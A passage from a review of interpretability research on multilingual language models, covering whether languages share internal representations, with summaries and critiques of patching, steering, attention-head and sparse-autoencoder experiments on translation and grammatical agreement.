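| TinyAya, English to Xhosa | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

For translation from Xhosa into English, ordinary text produced 99% as much improvement as translations did in Llama and 73% as much in TinyAya. For translation into Xhosa, it produced only 38% as much in Llama, but slightly more than translations did in TinyAya. All the scores into Xhosa remained very low, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence about reading a new language than about writing it.

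The translated data may also have been easy to match. When Brinton and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thai, fine-tuning on translations lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.2 to 10.3. The gain also may not come entirely from learning more Xhosa, because fine-tuning Llama on ordinary German text raised its Xhosa-to-English score by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning on Thai text had no such effect.

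Even so, the model gained eight points without a single translated training sentence, as one would expect if it could already express meaning in English and only needed to understand Xhosa better. But Brinton and colleagues, who make claims only about finished models, allow that a model may need parallel data in pretraining to develop multilingual representations at all. Shao and colleagues' models, for example, translated much worse when pretrained without bilingual documents. Brinton and colleagues also expect models to combine an interlingua with other mechanisms, since earlier work found components that specialise in translating single words.

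## Does the model use the representations that languages share?

Models use some of the representations their languages share, at least for simple word meanings and for agreement between subjects and verbs. A probe for grammatical number that transfers from English to Spanish can't establish this, because the model might also store number somewhere else and use that copy to choose verb forms. In that case, the probe would still work, but changing the direction it reads would not affect the verb.

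To test causally whether languages share a representation, researchers have to find an intervention in one language and predict what it will change in another. They also need controls, including outputs that the intervention should not change. If an intervention on grammatical number also turns "he" into "she", or has no more effect than a random change of the same size, it reveals little about number.

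### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For 200 such pairs, they copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

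| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the last token's state in layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the concept, so this state specifies the output language before it contains the concept. Dumas and colleagues mention a study by Fierro and colleagues that found the reverse order in factual recall, so the order may depend on the task.

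The model could still be storing "the German word for book" and translating it with a procedure specific to each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states of one concept over five prompts, each with a different input and output language. They put the average in place of the state at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. If each state is a concept vector z_C plus a language vector z_i, the average over k prompts is

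(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_i) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_i

so the concept survives and only the language parts blur together. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the right Chinese word became more probable than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same two languages brought no such gain. Several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement.

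However, one of the five prompts had Chinese as its source language, so the average included a state for the same word the model had to write. Copying could explain part of the gain, but not the experiment in which EuroLLM wrote *moulin*, because none of those prompts used French. Dumas and colleagues also had Llama 2 write definitions in English or French from averages that excluded the output language. These were about as close to dictionary definitions as, or closer than, those it wrote when given the word directly.

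The averaging test shows that the part of the states that languages share is enough to produce the right word. It can't rule out language-specific parts, because averaging removes them. Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple concepts, not words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

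In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates part of each layer's computation with a few learned features, to estimate which features activated which others.

In the middle layers, the three prompts activated many of the same features, including some for smallness, opposites and largeness. Near the input and output, the features were more language-specific. Some detected which language the prompt was in, and others promoted a particular word, such as *grand* in French.

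Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in all three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced words for "cold", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

The synonym experiment has the right form for a causal test, because an intervention found in English had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym features had to be made about four times as active as normal, so the experiment shares the limitation of Brinkmann and colleagues' steering test. English also had a special role, because the shared features were connected more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

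### A direction for number, found in one language

Early causal work on grammar looked at individual neurons. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how much each neuron affected the choice between singular and plural verbs. The most influential neurons overlapped significantly across languages in decoders, but not in encoders such as mBERT. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, found that models used the same circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese. This held even for models trained separately on each language, so similar circuits don't have to consist of the same parts.

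In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same direction works in different languages. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which need "is" and "are". If b is a hidden state from one sentence and s the corresponding state from the other, the intervention is

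new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where a is a direction of length 1. This replaces b's value along a with that of s and leaves everything else unchanged. With the English number direction (1, 0), it makes the clean swap from the earlier two-dimensional example, turning a Spanish singular into a Spanish plural. If Spanish encoded number on the other axis, the English direction would change nothing.

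Boguraev and colleagues used gradient descent to learn the direction a whose swap best made the model predict the other sentence's word. When they tested a direction learned from English on Spanish, both b and s came from Spanish sentences, so the swap carried over no English content. They studied mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2, all with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters.

| Construction | Example | Languages | Effect of typological distance |
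|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man/men near the cabinet is/are | 12 | −0.43 to −0.58 |
| Pronoun gender | James/Mary lied because he/she | 13 | −0.32 to −0.50 |
| Filler-gap | I know that/what she saw the/. | 7 | −0.54 to −1.04 |

In the filler-gap sentences, "what" is already the object of "saw", so the sentence can end after the verb, whereas with "that" the verb still needs an object. Together, the three constructions covered 15 languages.

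In all four models, directions from one language changed the predictions in other languages, including those with different scripts. The effect was significantly larger than in two controls. One kept the sentences but scored unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give" in place of "is" and "are". The other applied a direction to a different construction, such as a number direction to pronoun gender.

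The last column of the table gives the change in the intervention's score for each standard deviation of syntactic distance between the two languages. All the effects were significant. Smaller models did not share representations across languages more than larger ones did, which is further evidence against the idea that limited capacity forces this sharing.

Distance may matter for reasons other than syntax, because languages with similar syntax also shared more tokens and more cognates (words with a common origin). Boguraev and colleagues argue that a direction that only matched translated words would not transfer better between similar languages, but shared tokens and cognates could make it do so. A better argument against word matching is that number directions learned with "is" and "are" also worked on "has" and "have", and on the equivalent verbs in other languages.

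Some languages may also act as hubs, which both give and receive a lot of transfer. In mGPT, hubs tended to be languages whose syntax was close to the sample average, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. The amount of training text correlated weakly with being a hub for number and filler-gap sentences, but the correlation was 0.72 for gender. These results are suggestive at best, because each construction was tested in only 7 to 13 languages, mostly European.

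### Can a learned intervention create its own effect?

A search for a direction that changes the output might find one that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary text, though later layers would write a plural verb if it rose to 1. The search could settle on the diagonal direction a = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping a singular's value along a for a plural's gives

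(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the model writes a plural verb. The direction has connected an idle record of number to a switch that the model never normally touches. It could even transfer to Spanish if both coordinates behave the same way there.

The controls rule out two simpler failures. An intervention that scrambled the model's predictions would also affect unrelated words, and a general switch between the two members of any pair would work across constructions. But neither control measures how much of the effect the search can create on its own. To measure this, researchers could train directions to produce arbitrary answers and see how well those directions work. They could also delete a direction and check whether the model starts making mistakes. In the example above, deleting the first coordinate would not cause any.

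Another answer is to use directions that nobody optimised to change the output. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) fitted ordinary linear probes in XGLM 1.7B to distinguish correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in 17 languages. Rahbar then added one language's probe direction to the model's states while it read another language, and measured its preference for the correct sentence as the difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect sentences.

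Compared with random directions of the same size, a language's own direction strengthened this preference by 6.21 on average, and a direction from another language strengthened it by 2.85. The direction from another language strengthened it more than the random directions did in 223 of 272 combinations. These directions came from classifiers, so the search problem doesn't apply.

Directions from all 17 languages beat the random ones on average, even though four of the probes did no better than guessing on their own language. The Hindi probe was right only 37.5% of the time. A random direction may be too easy to beat, because it mostly points where the hidden states hardly vary.

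Rahbar also disagrees with Boguraev and colleagues about the effect of distance between languages, having found no significant trend when shuffling languages instead of pairs of languages (p = 0.155). Steering seemed to work less well between distant languages (r = −0.22), and the trend looked highly significant when each of the 272 ordered pairs counted as independent (p = 0.0006). But the pairs are not independent, because each of the 17 languages appears in 32 of them.

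Boguraev and colleagues' regression allows for differences in how well each language works overall, which partly addresses this problem. However, it appears to include cases where the training and test languages were the same. These cases have a distance of 0 and the intervention works best on them, so including them would make the effect of distance look larger. Rahbar's negative result isn't decisive either, because 17 languages are too few to rule out a modest trend. The evidence that causal sharing exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it declines with distance.

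### Do the same attention heads handle agreement?

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads instead of directions, using 29 languages and six models from five model families. In the tests used, 24 of the languages change the verb to match its subject, four don't, and English does so only in the third person singular ("he speaks").

The prompts asked for a conjugated verb, such as the Spanish *hablo* ("I speak") or *habla* ("he speaks"). The researchers ran the model on the prompt with "I", but replaced one head's output with what the same head produced for "he". If Δ is the score of the "he" ending minus the score of the "I" ending, the head's recovery is

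(Δ patched − Δ for "I") / (Δ for "he" − Δ for "I")

For example, if Δ is −2 for "I", 4 for "he" and 1 after patching, then patching the head recovers (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or half, of the difference. This gives each language a map of which heads matter, and the researchers correlated these maps between languages.

The maps were clearly similar across languages that inflect their verbs, even when the languages were not closely related. To include the other languages, Gidi and colleagues switched to a measure that tracks only the score of the correct ending. On this measure, inflecting languages were much more similar to each other than to non-inflecting ones. English resembled the inflecting languages more when the verb needed an *-s*. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuits when languages require the same grammatical operation.

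Noise could more simply explain the difference between the two groups. In Swedish, *talar* is correct for both "I" and "he", so patching has little to restore, and the map may be mostly noise. Noisy maps correlate poorly with all maps, including each other, and the maps for the non-inflecting languages were not very similar to one another. The same explanation applies to English verbs without *-s*. The similarity among inflecting languages is more informative, since noise can't produce it. But the researchers ignored whether a head helped or hindered the right ending, so a head with opposite effects in two languages would count as shared.

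They also report that shared heads attend to similar parts of the prompt, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each head's profile has only three entries (attention to the pronoun, the verb and everything else), and the last dominates. If the measure is cosine similarity, even the average profiles of inflecting and non-inflecting languages, which the paper presents as clearly different, have a similarity of about 0.98.

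These results, like Brinton and colleagues' results on translation heads, don't show that a head's output in Spanish could replace its output in German, because every patch stayed within one language.

### Similar features that are not interchangeable

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested interchangeability directly. They gave five models school mathematics problems in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that each model solved in all six languages (60 to 202 per model). They then trained two sparse autoencoders at each layer, one with ordinary training and one with a contrastive loss that rewards similar features for the same problem.

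For each pair of languages, they took the features active in both and replaced their values in one language with those from the other. They measured how much this disturbed the model's next prediction, per feature swapped. If greater similarity made features more interchangeable, swapping the contrastive features should have disturbed the prediction less.

| Model | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average gain in CKA from contrastive training | Layers with less disturbance |
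|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Similarity rose in all five models, but disturbance fell consistently only in Qwen. The mismatch was clearest in Gemma, where two languages shared about 90% of active features, yet swapping the features' values between languages changed the most probable next token in 18 to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. A feature can therefore be active in two languages without its values being interchangeable between them.

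The study probably overstates the failure. The models wrote a separate solution in each language, so the swapped states often came from different points in the reasoning, or from different solutions. Swapping states between two English solutions to the same problem might be nearly as disruptive, but Bogdanov and Huang had only one solution per problem in each language, so they couldn't test this. The features carried some shared content. Values from the same problem were less disruptive than values from a different problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and than shuffled values in 13 of 14.

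*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Gemma 2 9B. Adding feature directions derived from English improved the model's reasoning in Korean. Of the 28 features, 25 were active in both languages, and some responded to ideas such as equality or quantity. The two results are compatible because pushing a model towards the idea of equality requires much less precision than replacing the exact values of a hundred features.

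### Where language-specific processing enters

Even where languages share the middle layers, the model needs other parts to read and write each language. Harrasse and colleagues located these parts with the same kind of transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20 to 90% of the text. In the 12-layer models, features in the early and late layers mostly responded to particular languages. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in four-layer models, where all layers were about equally multilingual.

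A few features in the model's late layers were active on at least half of all tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched one language's features off and another's on, the right word in the new language rose in the model's ranking. Making it the top prediction usually took further adjustments, so these features have much, but not all, of the control over which language the model outputs.

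The early and late layers may also explain why a model answers correctly in English and fails in Arabic. The tokenizer was trained on data balanced across languages, but it often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble. Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Arabic, Chinese or German and found the largest changes in the late layers. They take this as a sign that weak late features cause much of the gap. But fine-tuning on any text might change the late layers most, and they did not fine-tune a model on English for comparison.

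The circuits that predicted determiners, such as "a" and "the", were also largely specific to each language. This fits what Schut and colleagues found for such words with the logit lens.
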